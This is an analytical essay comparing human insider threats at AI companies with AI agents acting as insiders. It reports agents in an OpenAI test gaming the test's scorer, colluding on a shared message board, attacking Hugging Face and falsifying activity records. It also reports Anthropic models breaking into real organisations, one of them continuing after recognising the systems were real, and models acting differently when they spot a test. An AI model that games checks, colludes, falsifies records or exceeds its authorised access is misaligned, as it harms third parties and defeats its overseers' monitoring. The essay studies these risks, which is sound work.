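AI staff probably have less financial motive to steal than Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium to buy a refrigerator. According to Tiền Phong, about 96 percent of Anthropic's employees own shares worth more than $1 million. People with that much to lose may hesitate to risk prison or dismissal. But wealth does not remove other motives, as the allegations against Xuechen Li suggest.

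Computer logs are a more important difference. A scientist could read a warhead design at Los Alamos without leaving a trace, whereas a company can record every question an employee asks a model. Logging should make some people easier to catch and deter others, as it reportedly did with the Mythos group.

Logs help only if someone reads them in time, which Google did not do in Linwei Ding's case. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed began in April 2026, but the company did not find them until it reviewed its test records in late July. The amount of material to check is growing rapidly. Financial Express reports that by August, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in its research teams. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of the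 company's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. A malicious employee's requests would be a tiny part of this activity.

The remaining physical steps matter most for biological attacks. Ivins already had anthrax and long experience with it. Most AI employees have neither, which is a strong reason to expect fewer successful biological attacks from them than from the same number of biodefense scientists.

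Finally, AI staff have had little time to become dangerous. Almost nobody has worked at a frontier AI company for as long as Ivins had worked at his laboratory before the anthrax letters. A model may also be ahead of the public versions for only a few months. But a newer model usually replaces it, so the same employees keep their privileged access, and some of the Los Alamos spies needed only months.

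Copyable weights, fast hiring and foreign interest mainly increase the risk of theft, while the physical steps an attacker must still carry out mainly reduce the chance that a biological attack succeeds. A theft rate well above 1 per million seems justified for AI staff, and 400 per million is a reasonable pessimistic figure. The evidence does not justify raising the rate of attempted mass killing much above the biodefense estimate of 4 per million, which is already uncertain.

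### When the models break the rules

AI agents, as well as staff, can cause harm from inside an AI company. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person telling them to. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

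On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Each was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, and many of the agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

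METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on a check for cheating, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

Cooperation between agents is a particular security concern because a company that uses one agent to check another is applying something like the two-person rule, which is weak against conspirators. One agent acted as coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the activity records that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

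The investigators could not examine everything. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and METR says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The only payment METR accepted was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that its models had broken into real organisations in six of them, four of which affected the same organisation. Staff had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had left the connection open.

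The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the attempt to make models pursue the goals their developers intend). That reasonably describes the open connection, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing after it recognised the mistake.

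Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that two newer models acted harmfully much less often, but still at "concerning rates". The models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one. By the time of its share offering, Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

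Pistillo and colleagues argue that incidents like these should count as insider threats, because a model with authorised access can leak, steal or sabotage much as an employee can. They point out that most insider programs refer only to people. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer similarly suggest replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition of an insider. They expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones, but note that most AI systems can't yet do much physical damage directly.

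A company can place the same model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves, which nobody could do with an employee like Ivins. In principle, this would solve the problem of estimating a rate from one or two cases, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, as Anthropic's simulation suggests.

### Why incident counts cannot rank the two risks

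Although 700 agents attacked and only a handful of human insiders at AI companies are known, these counts don't show that models are the greater danger, partly because the populations are so different. The attackers were about 58 percent of the agents on the message board but only about 1 to 4 percent of all the agents OpenAI launched, depending on how many tens of thousands it launched.

The agents were also communicating, and they were copies of a small number of models. A flaw in one model can affect thousands of agents at once. The Hugging Face attack is therefore better understood as a single event with many participants than as 700 separate failures of judgement, which it would have been if 700 employees had independently decided to attack another company. The formula for independent insiders doesn't apply to it.

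Converting AI incidents to a rate per working year does not make them comparable with the laboratory cases. If Anthropic's 141,006 runs lasted half an hour on average, they would add up to about 35 working years of 2,000 hours each, and three breached organisations would equal a rate of about 85,000 per million working years. If the average run lasted four hours, the rate would be about 11,000. Both rates are far above any human rate in the laboratory cases, but the models had been instructed to break into something.

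No laboratory has tested its staff in that way. A closer human equivalent would be to tell guards that a real vault was part of a training exercise and count how many broke in. Anthropic also ran its tests without the usual safeguards, whereas human insiders usually acted under ordinary working conditions and knew they were breaking the rules.

What companies check for and disclose also distorts the counts. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the two victims it could initially reach had not noticed anything. Other developers may have similar incidents in records they haven't checked. Companies may be equally reluctant to publicise thefts by employees, which the public usually hears about only through a lawsuit or prosecution. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether the models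 deceived people and what in their training caused the behaviour. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether two incidents that look alike in a list have the same implications.

The incidents vary just as much in severity, and adding them up would treat them all as equal. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, models obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets. The anthrax letters killed five people.

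### The part played by staff

Human decisions contributed to both kinds of incident. The Mythos Preview case apparently began with a reckless contractor. In the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, staff gave capable models permission to attack simulated systems, and the barriers around the tests were weaker than the staff believed.

The public evidence about those tests shows carelessness more clearly than recklessness. Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection, and that checking the connections before the tests and monitoring during them would have helped. Nobody has shown that an employee knew of the danger and ignored it. The question is more open at OpenAI, because METR mentions earlier incidents during training. If staff knew about those incidents and launched the July test without stronger barriers, the decision would look reckless. METR's investigation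 did not cover this.

Better checks can prevent a mistake about an internet connection, but they are less effective when a manager knows a test is unsafe and runs it anyway.

### Which risk is larger inside a company?

One reason to worry more about the models is the amount of work they do. If agents work six times as many hours as Anthropic's 5,300 employees, they do the work of about 32,000 people. They can also act much faster than a person, and thousands of them may share the same flaw. Four of Anthropic's models have broken into outside organisations, whereas no Anthropic employee is publicly known to have done so.

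The models are also becoming more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. He made this forecast while arguing for slower development, but in the Hugging Face attack hundreds of agents had already cooperated for days in ways their developer had not intended.

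People who consider human misuse the greater risk can point to the purpose of the attacks so far. METR thinks the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to pass a test, and Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. A malicious employee would have a purpose beyond the test and could wait for a good opportunity. If that employee had permission to run hundreds of agents without safeguards, they could tell the agents whom to attack and would not need any of them to disobey.

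A company can also withdraw or retrain a misbehaving model, but it cannot recover stolen weights. Many of the agents at OpenAI left a long written record of what they were doing, and a patient spy would avoid leaving one.

Unauthorised acts by models are probably already more common inside AI companies than serious misuse by staff. A deliberate attempt to kill many people still seems more likely to begin with a person, because some human insiders have wanted to cause terror or death and no model in the 2026 incidents is known to have had such an aim. This difference in intent would shrink if models began to pursue harmful goals of their own outside tests, and it would matter less if they could do comparable damage while pursuing ordinary goals.
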